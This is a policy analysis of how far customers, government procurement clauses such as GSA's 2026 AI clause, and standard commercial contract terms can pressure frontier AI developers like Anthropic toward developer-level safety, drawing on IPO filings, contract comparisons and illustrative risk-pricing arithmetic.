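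This advice is mostly sensible, though GCC High shows that the government can have little choice even when it makes the final decision. Schoemaker published in May 2024, seven months before GCC High was approved, and was more confident in FedRAMP's outside assessors than ProPublica's findings justify.

He also expects outside audits of AI to be manageable because an auditor would examine a single product instead of the whole company's practices. That could work well for deployment-level safety, since a hospital's auditor can test one note-taking system without visiting the company that trained the model. But developer-level safety consists largely of company practices, such as how the developer protects its model weights and what it does after a worrying test, so an audit limited to the product would miss most of what matters to people who never use it.

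When buyers demand security for their own files, they also help protect the model's weights, because strict limits on employee access protect both. But security that satisfies a bank may be too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service, and a bank has little reason to pay for stronger protection.

Government security requirements have the same limit, even though the theft of a powerful model might harm the government too. FedRAMP's newer guidance confines its review to systems that can directly affect customers' information. Under the 2026 rules, a vendor must report an incident that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. If thieves copied a model's weights without touching that data, the developer would not have to tell FedRAMP under this definition. The government could widen the definition to include stolen weights and use the existing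 reporting system.

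## Sales and market data: who buys frontier AI and how easily they can leave

Federal agencies had little leverage over Microsoft because they could not realistically stop using its software. Anthropic's customers can mostly leave when they like, but hardly any spend enough for their departure to matter much to the company.

The best evidence comes from the prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public, and a 2 November amendment that added third-quarter results. Less is known about OpenAI's and Google's customers.

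### Who pays Anthropic

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, attributes about $13.1 billion of this, or 80 percent, to businesses that pay according to how much they use. They pay per token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes, so they can halve their spending overnight without cancelling anything.

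Two customers that Anthropic did not name each accounted for 12 percent of its 2025 revenue, or about $550 million (McEachran, 2026, *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*). Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two tools for programmers, but nobody has confirmed it (程, 2026, *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, a report from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI). Both tools let their users choose among models from several developers, so if the guess is right, Anthropic's biggest customers were also among those that could most easily replace it.

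By 2026 that dependence had eased. In the first nine months of the year, no customer accounted for more than 10 percent of revenue, and the five largest together made up about a quarter. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), citing the amended filing, reports that about 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million over the previous year, more than 1,900 at least $1 million, and more than 11,900 at least $100,000. This last group, which includes the other two, brought in 74 percent of revenue, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid an average of about $230 each.

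The largest buyers have not necessarily lost influence as their shares of sales have shrunk, because they now spend much more. The top five spent an average of about $1.7 billion each in nine months, three times what either of the two biggest customers spent in all of 2025. If a safety measure has a fixed cost, a buyer's influence depends more on how much it spends than on its share of sales. In the earlier bargaining example, a buyer that was certain to leave without a $200 million measure had to spend more than $333 million a year to win it alone. The average top-five customer spends far more than that. Reaching the same total would take 34 customers spending $10 million each, or 167 hospital groups spending $2 million each.

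The share matters more for a measure such as delaying a release, which costs more as the company grows.

Some of Anthropic's revenue, however, gives it a reason not to enforce its own rules strictly. The company estimated that customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Many of these breaches may have been harmless, but strict enforcement could cost Anthropic as much as losing one of its five biggest customers.

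### Short notice for customers, long contracts for Anthropic

Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. According to Sacra, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases at the end of September. That is less than eleven weeks of sales at the third-quarter rate.

Anthropic has much less freedom with its own suppliers. It must pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computers, and can end the agreement only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026). It has similar agreements with Google and Microsoft. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026.

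This ought to make Anthropic sensitive to its customers as a group, because the rent on its data centres would stay the same if a tenth of them left. Each dollar of sales is also very profitable before those wider costs. By Kahn's figures, serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue.

But Anthropic has enough money to wait out a boycott by a few dozen hospitals. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)).

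### Changing the model and leaving the developer

Suppose a hospital group has built a note-taking tool on Claude, which it buys through Microsoft's cloud. If its engineers replace Opus, one of Anthropic's more expensive models, with the cheaper Sonnet, Anthropic keeps the customer. If they switch to an OpenAI model in the same cloud account, Anthropic loses the business but Microsoft does not. Leaving Microsoft as well would mean moving the tool and the patient data elsewhere. Figures on how often companies "switch models" can overstate the threat to developers because they may include customers who only switched between models from the same developer.

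A hospital that buys its AI tool from Epic can't make any of these changes. To leave the AI developer, it may have to leave Epic, which also holds its patient records. Software companies therefore have much of the practical power to switch developers, and they can move thousands of customers at once.

Even a simple change takes work. Instructions that engineers have refined for one model may work badly with another and need rewriting. Doctors then have to check a sample of the new drafts, since a model that writes better on average can still make a new kind of mistake with drug doses. Staff may also have projects and reusable instructions saved in the old system. The security team has to review how the new developer handles data, although it can skip part of this review if the hospital already has an agreement with the cloud company.

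Anthropic's products can make it easier or harder for customers to switch to another developer. Its Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect AI systems to databases and other software, which should make those connections easier to reuse with a competitor's model. But its Managed Agents service runs customers' automated tasks on Anthropic's own system, so customers who leave have to rebuild more.

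Many companies make it easier to leave a developer by using two from the start. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and shift work between them as new releases change which is better at a particular task. This lets them move only part of their work, an option that the sportswear company Active did not use with its factories. An AI customer could move a tenth of its work after a bad audit and bring it back once the developer had fixed the problem.

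### Customers move for price and quality

Customers do switch developers. In April 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the company-card provider Ramp, cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ramp's data cover only its own customers' payments, but payments are better evidence than market-share surveys by venture capital firms that own part of a developer. Those firms benefit if that developer appears to be ahead, and they may survey people they already know.

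Anthropic's lead soon looked less secure. Its revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, down from 144 percent in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to several Claude models that users disliked, a strong new OpenAI model, and the data-retention terms on Anthropic's Fable model. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. This is one commentator's reading, and growth that fast is little evidence that customers were leaving. But if he is right, buyers objected to how Anthropic handled their data, which is a deployment-level concern.

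Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing legal contracts, had a different reason for shifting much of its model spending to OpenAI. Anthropic had launched a competing legal product. Even Anthropic's best-known appeal to customers' trust, a Super Bowl campaign promising to keep Claude free of advertisements, did not concern dangerous abilities or stolen model weights.

Price matters too. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, three times what the safety measure in the bargaining example would cost in a year. Pressure was not the only reason for the cuts, since lower prices also attract more use. Still, the figure suggests that a developer can afford expensive changes when customers will reward them.

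So buyers can leave easily and still have almost no influence over developer-level safety. Suppose, for illustration, that the hospital with its own tool spends $2 million a year on Claude and would have to pay $500,000 to change developers. A competitor that is 40 percent cheaper would save it $800,000 a year, enough to recover the switching cost in under eight months, so Anthropic can expect it to leave. If a competitor instead offered the same price and quality but better-guarded weights, the hospital would have no savings to offset the switching cost, and Anthropic can expect it to stay.

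Cheaper switching would help only a little. If the change cost $50,000 instead, the hospital would still lose money by leaving over the weights. It might leave anyway on principle, which it could more easily afford at the lower cost, but it would be only one of thousands of customers its size.

Anthropic's figures suggest that few of its larger existing customers are cutting back. Its *net revenue retention* was about 900 percent in September 2026, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total, counting those who had left as zero. Because this is a total, a few huge increases could hide the departure of many small customers.

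### OpenAI and Google

Institutional buyers probably matter less to OpenAI than to Anthropic. More than a billion people were using ChatGPT every week by August 2026, while Anthropic has concentrated on businesses. Google can add its Gemini models to Search, Android and its office software, and it has one of the world's largest advertising businesses to fall back on. A customer that gets Gemini with its office software may not have a separate AI contract to cancel.

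The three companies' revenues are also hard to compare. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a marketing expense. OpenAI excludes the cut from its own revenue, and has told investors that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic says its method is consistent with accounting rules, but OpenAI's is closer to measuring what a developer would lose if a customer left, since Anthropic keeps only part of the price.

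### The companies in the middle

Amazon and Google have far more influence over Anthropic than any ordinary customer. Their clouds handled 11 percent of its sales in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025. The share was 48 percent in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026); McEachran gives the same figure for the first nine months. Most of this money comes from other companies that buy Claude through their Amazon or Google cloud accounts, and no single customer accounts for more than a tenth of Anthropic's sales.

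The platforms kept about 16 cents of every dollar of these sales in 2025. They can see Anthropic's prices and terms, and they collect much of the money that customers owe it. They also rent it computers, own shares in it, buy its models for their own use, and develop competing models. If a bank switches from Gemini to Claude but stays on Google's cloud, Google loses a sale but earns a commission and rent from Anthropic.

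A cloud platform could in theory refuse to list a model until an outside body had tested it for dangerous abilities. The developer would then have to take the test or lose a large part of its sales, a choice that thousands of small buyers can't force on it. Such a rule would work like the soy traders' list, without each customer having to threaten anything.

The platforms have strong reasons not to do this. Delaying a popular model would cost them commissions and could send customers to another cloud. Amazon and Google would also lower the value of their own shares in Anthropic. Their agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, though either company can waive its cap. Since both sell competing models, Anthropic could reasonably suspect that a safety rule was meant to slow it down.

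According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's business partners hold most of a class of shares that carries no votes, which limits their formal control. Their influence comes mainly from computing capacity and sales, neither of which Anthropic can easily replace.

### Minimum-spend contracts

Anthropic has been trying to make it harder for customers to leave. It offers discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts, commit to minimum spending and give up the right to cancel. Customers who accept get a lower price but lose future influence over the developer. A buyer committed to paying $10 million next year, for example, can't credibly threaten to take that money elsewhere.

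Not every customer wants such a deal. Michael Levine, finance chief of the software company Fireblocks, told Axios that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space" because another developer may suddenly have the better model. Customers' commitments rose by 28 percent between June and September, more slowly than quarterly revenue. Anthropic therefore seems to be signing more long contracts without becoming less dependent on customers who can leave.

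Long contracts could still help a buyer who cares about safety, provided it negotiates before it signs. Anthropic wants predictable income to offset its enormous costs, so a customer offering three years of guaranteed spending has bargaining power. It could ask for the right to cancel if the developer releases a model without completing an agreed set of tests. If the customer asks only for a discount, it will have to wait three years for another chance to negotiate safety terms.

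### When computing capacity is scarce

A customer's threat to leave also carries less weight when a developer has more demand than it can serve. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that if Anthropic's data centres come online late, the company has to limit usage, keep new customers waiting or rent more expensive computers. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that usage limits had already frustrated many of Anthropic's customers.

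In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion renting computers at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts. If a customer had left then, the company could have rented less of this capacity or given it to someone else. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third, equivalent to gaining a customer that spends $10 million a year about every hour.

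This could change quickly. Anthropic has committed to pay for a huge amount of computing capacity over the next decade, and if demand falls short, it will be paying for computers it doesn't use. Large buyers would then have a much stronger bargaining position. But they would probably ask for lower prices before better safety practices, and a developer under financial pressure might also be tempted to spend less on safety work.

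### Leaving for an open-weight model

Buyers can also turn to *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone with suitable computers can run them. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The American company Fireworks runs the newer Kimi K3 entirely within the United States and keeps none of its customers' data. A hospital that worries about prices, or about a developer storing its patients' records, can therefore leave a closed developer without switching to another one, such as OpenAI.

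That makes its threats more believable on the subjects where they were already believable. An open-weight model is a poor alternative for a buyer worried about theft, since the weights are available to everyone, including people who want to remove the model's safeguards. If someone later discovers a dangerous ability, the developer cannot take back the copies. Open weights do let outside researchers examine and test the model without asking permission. But researchers cannot tell from the weights what tests the developer ran before release, or how it would handle a more powerful, unpublished model.

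Cheap open-weight models may also make frontier developers more reluctant to accept expensive safety measures. If a developer passes the cost on to customers, those who care only about price can move to a model whose developer hasn't accepted such measures, which would be another form of leakage.

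## Government contract clauses: what public buyers now require

The US federal government is one of the few Anthropic customers big enough to write its own contract terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which also runs FedRAMP, negotiates contracts that agencies across the government buy through, so a clause it adds can apply to many AI purchases.

Since 19 October 2026, GSA has had to include clause 552.239-7001 in new contracts for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), by the law firm Burr & Forman, called the first draft the most comprehensive attempt so far to define what AI contractors owe the federal government. The clause is a good test of what a powerful buyer asks for when part of its job is to protect the public.

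### Rules and discounts in 2025

In April 2025 the White House budget office sent agencies one memorandum on using AI and another on buying it. The second, M-25-22, told them to avoid depending on one vendor, favour American products, and stop vendors from training commercial models on government data without permission. In July an executive order added the political condition that agencies buy only LLMs that followed two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

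A further memorandum in December explained what vendors might have to disclose. According to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), this could include test results for a model's bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy. Those results would help an agency choose a chatbot but would not show whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

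Meanwhile, GSA was using the government's size to get low prices. Its OneGov programme negotiates for all agencies together, and in 2025 several developers agreed to supply their models almost free. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists prices of $1 per user for Claude and $0.47 per agency for Gemini.

Such a low price gives an agency no financial leverage over the developer. At $1 per user, an agency with 10,000 users would pay $10,000. Serving them probably cost more than that, so the developer would have saved money if the agency had left. The developers presumably hoped officials would come to rely on their products and pay full price later. GSA could have asked for safety evidence in return for that opportunity, but it negotiated a discount instead.

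Wilkinson reports that by October 2026 agencies were struggling with their dependence on the promotional prices. OpenAI and then Anthropic switched to charging by use, and Anthropic offered agencies 40 percent off with no minimum purchase. Agencies can now deprive a developer of substantial revenue by using its model less, though the discount weakens this threat. If an agency's usage would cost $10 million at full price and costs Anthropic $4 million to serve, the discount cuts the profit at stake from $6 million to $2 million.

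### Three versions of one clause

GSA published the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* on 6 March 2026 as part of a routine update to its main catalogue of contracts. After companies objected to the short time for responses, it extended the deadline to 3 April. The draft covered every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" and banned foreign AI systems and foreign-made components. It made the company that signed the contract responsible for every other company behind the model. If the government ended the contract because the model was politically biased, the contractor had to pay the reasonable cost of removing the system, with no upper limit.

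The second draft, in June, applied only where an LLM would process government data. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the switch from a foreign ban to screening for risky foreign ownership. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists other concessions, including protection for trade secrets, a cap on removal costs, and a written warning with time to fix problems before termination.

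But parts of the June draft were stricter. It required contractors to report "any known non-adherence" to the clause, however trivial, within 72 hours. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explained that contractors also had to pass the clause's duties down the whole supply chain, to developers and operators that might have no contract with the government.

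GSA received more than 75 comments on this version. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that most contractors do not run the underlying model and cannot make its developer accept terms that the developer's standard contract rules out. For example, the draft required contractors to certify whether a model had been configured to comply with foreign laws, which developers typically do not tell their customers. In these comments, the companies between the buyer and the developer describe the same problem that the hospital buying through Epic has.

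The chip company Nvidia raised the opposite case, in which the publisher of an open-weight model never sees any government data. Palantir, which sells data and AI platforms to agencies, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Just as buyers can threaten to leave a supplier, some companies warned that they might seek government contracts outside GSA, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

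GSA conceded much of this in the final version, released at the end of September. The clause no longer covers AI that a contractor uses only internally. The 72-hour rule applies to material violations, and duties flow down only to subcontractors that handle government data. The clause caps removal costs at 25 percent of the affected order, so a contractor could owe at most $500,000 on a $2 million order. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) notes one change in the government's favor. The June draft let the government suspend use of a model until the contractor fixed its performance problems, whereas the final clause allows suspension "at any time".

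Contractors influenced the text, and so did Tillipman, who had proposed a three-part test for deciding when records of how officials use a model deserve protection. GSA adopted a very similar test.

Nvidia summed up the argument on flow-down in its comment: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That rule is sensible for protecting the data but bad for developer-level safety, which depends on the company that trained the model and guards its weights. If a cloud company runs the model on its own servers and the developer never handles an agency's data, the final clause may place no duties on the developer.

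GSA could also rescind the clause quickly, much as the White House budget office withdrew the software security form with a short memo. For now, the clause is a *class deviation*, an agency-wide departure from the normal regulations, which GSA intends to follow with a formal rule.

### What contractors now owe

The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes the final clause's scope and definitions. Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026) covers the terms on testing and replacing models. The table groups the main duties and rights by whom they protect.

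| Subject | What the final clause provides | Level of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The government owns its prompts and the model's answers, but not material the contractor already had | Deployment |
| Access to data | Hosting and support companies may see government data only as far as the work requires | Deployment |
| Deletion | The contractor deletes government data and custom-built models at the end, and documents it | Deployment |
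| Flow-down | Subcontractors that handle government data take on the duties too | Deployment |
| Violations | The contractor reports material violations within 72 hours | Deployment |
| Foreign control | Limits apply to foreign origin and ownership, with exceptions for fully open models | Deployment |
| Activity records | The contractor supplies a summary of the steps and sources that the system records | Deployment |
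| Replacement models | The contractor makes reasonable efforts to let agencies try a major new version for 30 days, or a minor one for 15 | Deployment |
| Accuracy | The contractor makes reasonable efforts to train and configure the model for accuracy and objectivity | Deployment |
| Weaker guardrails | The contractor reports material changes within seven days of identifying them | Partly developer |
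| Testing | The government may run its own tests, including for safety | Partly developer |
| Suspension | The government may stop using the model at any time | Either |
| Removal costs | The contractor pays up to 25 percent of the order after termination for cause | Deployment |

Only two of these 13 terms, the seven-day notice and the testing right, deal even partly with developer-level safety. The right to suspend could help enforce either kind of term.

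The seven-day notice covers changes that materially increase bias, make answers less truthful or weaken a model's guardrails. The contractor must report the reason for the change, how it evaluated the change and any harm it found. If a developer materially loosens the filter that stops its model from explaining how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the contractor must report it even if the agency only uses the model to summarise letters and is no worse off. This is one of very few purchase terms through which a customer could learn of a new danger to other people.

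The notice requirement is still weak protection. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the changed model may already be in use. The agency cannot veto the change or make the developer undo it. The contractor tells the agency, not the public. Most contracting officers know little about pathogens, so the warning would help only if they passed it to somebody who did.

The testing right could do more for safety. The government may run automated tests using its own benchmarks and assess "safety" and any other factor it chooses. The contractor must use its best efforts to provide the necessary tools. GSA could ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests frontier models, to design tests for dangerous abilities. An agency that disliked the results could then suspend the model without proving a breach.

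However, these tests would cover a model the government had already bought, in the form government employees use. They could miss what the same model would do without its filters, which matters if someone steals the weights. They also would not cover a more powerful model the developer had kept for its own staff, and no benchmark can show who has access to the weights.

The terms on replacement models still leave the government dependent on developers, because GSA can't give agencies more time than the developer allows. The contractor need only make reasonable efforts to provide the 30 days. If another company controls the old model's retirement, the contractor must pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the replacement once it becomes available.

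### "Any lawful purpose" and "unbiased AI"

The March draft would have weakened some safeguards. It licensed agencies to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA published it shortly after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes the draft as turning the Pentagon's demand in that dispute into a standard term for every AI vendor.

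Vendors would have had to switch off the filters, built-in instructions and usage rules around a model wherever these interfered with a lawful request, but they would not have had to retrain the model. A vendor's ban on using its model to profile protesters, for example, would not have applied to an agency that could do so legally. Baker Botts also noted that removing refusals could break the same draft's requirement that answers be truthful, because vendors make models refuse some questions whose answers are unreliable.

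The March draft already contained the seven-day notice requirement for weaker guardrails. An agency would therefore have been told when a developer chose to relax safeguards, while being entitled to ignore those that interfered with its own work. This makes sense if the aim was to give the government control over its own tools, but it would have done little to protect people from the government's use of them.

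The June draft contained a narrower licence, which PSC welcomed. Will's description of the final clause mentions neither a licence for any lawful purpose nor a ban on refusals, so GSA may have dropped both. GSA had faced strong objections to the first draft, but it is hard to know how much they influenced this part of the clause.

GSA rewrote the "unbiased AI" language twice. In March, contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model was truthful and did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". In June, GSA removed the example but made the duty absolute, so that contractors "must ensure" compliance. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that no existing model can guarantee truthful answers, and that nobody can objectively test whether one is "neutral, nonpartisan". It also objected that a company could be punished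 for the behaviour of a base model it had only configured.

Both drafts tied removal costs specifically to these principles. A contractor risked this extra charge if its model seemed too political, but not if it weakened the model's guardrails against cyberattacks.

The final clause drops most of this language and requires only reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Tillipman welcomed the change. But agencies must still follow the 2025 executive order, and contractors must still explain on request how they test for the principles. The government also keeps the right to check models for "unsolicited ideological content". EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, said she did not know exactly what that meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new wording still left officials some room to put political pressure on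 vendors, though less than before. The right to suspend a model at any time probably gives them more room, because an official who dislikes a model's answers need not show that the contractor did anything wrong.

The final wording on accuracy applies to how contractors "design, train, and configure" a model, so GSA is evidently willing to use a purchase contract to influence training when it cares about the result. Requiring contractors to test for dangerous abilities before release would be no more intrusive, and compliance would be much easier to check than objectivity.

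### Europe, Britain and California

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI protect a wider group of people. Procurement specialists working with the European Commission first published them in 2023 and revised them in March 2025 to match the AI Act. The full version is for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who receives a welfare benefit, and a lighter version is for other systems.

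Under the full version, the supplier must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, check the quality of its data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The public body can audit the supplier's compliance. These terms also protect people outside the contract, such as someone applying for a benefit. But the clauses concern harm from the system the public body is buying, so they would not help the victims of an attack that used a stolen copy of the underlying model. The clauses are also voluntary and leave payment and liability to the rest of the contract.

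In Europe, the demands on frontier developers come mainly from the AI Act. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A European city therefore does not need to negotiate these requirements. It could still help by asking its software supplier which model the product uses and whether the model's developer complies with the Act.

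Britain relies more on guidance. A government procurement note from February 2025, PPN 017, suggests that buyers ask bidders whether they used AI to write their bids and whether they will use it to deliver the service. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities by agreement with developers, but testing is not a condition of selling to the government. A rule that departments buy only models the institute has tested would make it one without requiring a new testing body.

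In September 2023, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order that led, the following March, to state guidelines on buying generative AI. Officials must assess the risks before a purchase, and bidders must disclose any generative AI in what they sell. The disclosure rule makes it harder for an agency to acquire a model unknowingly, a common problem in public bodies. It is less certain whether such guidelines change the contracts. Most of the AI contract provisions that Kim and Kesari studied in California, Florida and Utah were boilerplate, though some of those contracts may be older than the guidelines.

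### Will private buyers copy the clause?

There is little evidence so far that GSA's clause is spreading to private contracts, which is unsurprising because it took effect in October. Zava, who writes about managing technology, recommends on a blog that companies copy the clause's testing period and its notice of weaker guardrails when they renew their AI contracts, though Zava doesn't expect them to have GSA's bargaining power. This advice doesn't show that any company has followed it.

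Federal contractors have a stronger reason to pass such terms on. In December 2025, Fox Rothschild advised them to demand from LLM developers the same documentation the contractors would owe the government. If enough contractors did so, developers might find it simpler to offer the documents to everyone. But contractors' comments on the June draft suggest that developers often refuse to change their standard terms, and a contractor that needs a particular model will probably accept the refusal.

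Some terms should spread to other customers more easily than others. Once a developer has written a notice telling the government about weaker guardrails, it can send that notice to every other customer using the same model with almost no extra work. Special rules for storing and deleting government data are harder to extend because the developer has to apply them to each account. It may instead limit them to a separate government version, as cloud companies did under FedRAMP.

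Even if similar terms appear in private contracts, the clause may not be the cause. On 30 September, before the clause took effect, Anthropic told customers that it would retire one of its Sonnet models on 30 November. That gave them 61 days to move to the recommended replacement, about twice the clause's testing period. A bank that now negotiated a 30-day period would be putting less time in its contract than Anthropic already provides. The evidence for the clause's influence would be stronger if developers that had never promised private customers a seven-day warning about weaker guardrails began to do so.

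## Commercial contracts and why they do not price catastrophic risk

GSA wrote its own AI clause, but most companies start from the developer's standard contract. These contracts determine who pays when something goes wrong, so they are one way carelessness could cost a developer money.

### What the standard terms cover

Suppose a hospital pays Anthropic $2 million a year, and a faulty update puts wrong drug doses into its doctors' notes. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* include a *liability cap*, which limits what Anthropic would owe to the fees the hospital paid in the previous 12 months, or $2 million. The hospital also could not claim for indirect losses, such as income lost while the tool is switched off. It might struggle to recover even the $2 million, because Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and makes customers responsible for checking the answers.

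The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has the same 12-month cap, but it is slightly better for customers because the cap does not apply if OpenAI was grossly negligent. Google sells Gemini to businesses largely through Google Cloud, whose standard agreement has also capped liability at 12 months' fees. These terms are not unique to AI. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages*, an entry in a database of online contracts, counts similar exclusions of indirect losses at 292 of 352 platforms.

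| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities, unpaid fees, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Indemnities |
| Indirect losses | Excluded, except after gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of security or confidentiality | Excluded, except under indemnities |
| Copyright claims by outsiders | OpenAI defends the customer and pays | Anthropic defends the customer and pays |
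| Changes to the service | Notice if an update materially reduces what the service can do, with a right to leave | No promise of notice in the main terms |
| Audit | A copy of the latest independent security audit, once a year on request | No right in the main terms |
| Customer data | Deleted within 30 days of the contract ending, except abusive content | Destroyed on request, with exceptions, but kept for 30 days by default for the most capable models |

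The big exception to both caps is copyright. If a publisher sues the hospital because Claude copied a textbook, Anthropic will defend the hospital and pay any judgment, however large. This promise to cover someone else's losses is called an *indemnity*. OpenAI's *Service Terms* extend its indemnity to what enterprise customers do with the model's answers. Google, Microsoft and several others had made similar promises by the end of 2023, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. The promises have exceptions. For example, Anthropic won't pay if the claim arises from the customer's changes to the answer, or if the customer should have known that its use was infringing.

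Developers will accept unlimited liability for copyright claims, a risk that might put customers off. They can probably afford it. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance did not fully cover, was about 1 percent of the cash and credit it had in September 2026. Copyright owners are also easy to identify and quick to sue, so a customer's lawyers understand the protection they are asking for.

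Neither company promises business customers that it will test for dangerous abilities, protect its model weights or delay a release after a bad result. OpenAI comes closest by letting a customer end the agreement if OpenAI materially weakens the overall security of its services. But the customer must give notice within five business days after the change, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce the change under the agreement. The right would also be hard to apply to the computers where OpenAI trains its next model.

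Customers have few rights to information from Anthropic, though Anthropic can require them to answer reasonable questions about how they use Claude. European privacy law does give customers a right to audit companies that process personal data for them, which vendors usually set out in a separate data agreement. A hospital could use this right to check what happens to patient records, but not to see the results of tests on whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

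### Pricing a $100 billion disaster

A hypothetical disaster that would cost the world $100 billion, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, has an expected loss of $10 million a year. A large hospital group that would bear $200 million of the damage has an expected loss of $20,000 a year. If the group pays the developer $5 million a year, the developer's liability to it is also capped at $5 million, and the right to collect that sum after the disaster is worth $500 a year.

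These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the group's lawyers are unlikely to spend much time on the subject. Persuading the developer to raise the cap tenfold, to $50 million, would add protection worth $4,500 a year, which might not cover the legal fees for the first meeting.

Most of the harm falls on people who have no contract with the developer. In the example, the hospital group bears 0.2 percent of it. A measure that halved the risk would be worth $5 million a year to the world but only $10,000 to the group. The group would also prefer another customer to pay for it. The other victims could sue for negligence, and the cap would not bind them because they never agreed to it. But they would have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused their losses, which could be difficult if criminals had stolen the model and used it years later.

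The developer might also be unable to pay. Anthropic has more money than people who make this argument usually assume. With about $228 billion in cash, investments and credit after its share sale, it could on paper pay for a $100 billion disaster, though its computing commitments are far larger, but it could not pay for a $1 trillion one. Once the damages exceed everything a company has, a worse disaster costs its owners nothing more, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no extra reason to prevent the worst cases. Smaller developers would reach that point at much lower damages.

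A disaster would also hit many customers at once. Suppose 10,000 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance a year of an accident costing $1 million. If the accidents are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and in most years between 80 and 120. It can cover them with a bit more than $100 million in premiums and a modest reserve. Suppose instead that all the hospitals use the same model, and that each year there is a 1 percent chance that it fails everywhere. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but it comes as $10 billion in about one year in 100 and nothing in the others. The insurer has to keep far more money in reserve or refuse to sell the policy. A developer that promised to compensate every customer in full would be in the same position.

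Nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, either. At 1 in a million, the hospital group's expected loss would be $200 a year. At 1 in 100, it would be $2 million, which is worth a serious negotiation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, while many buyers presumably give it no thought. Car insurers can settle such disagreements by counting crashes, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to count. A contract also could not compensate buyers for human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the payment.

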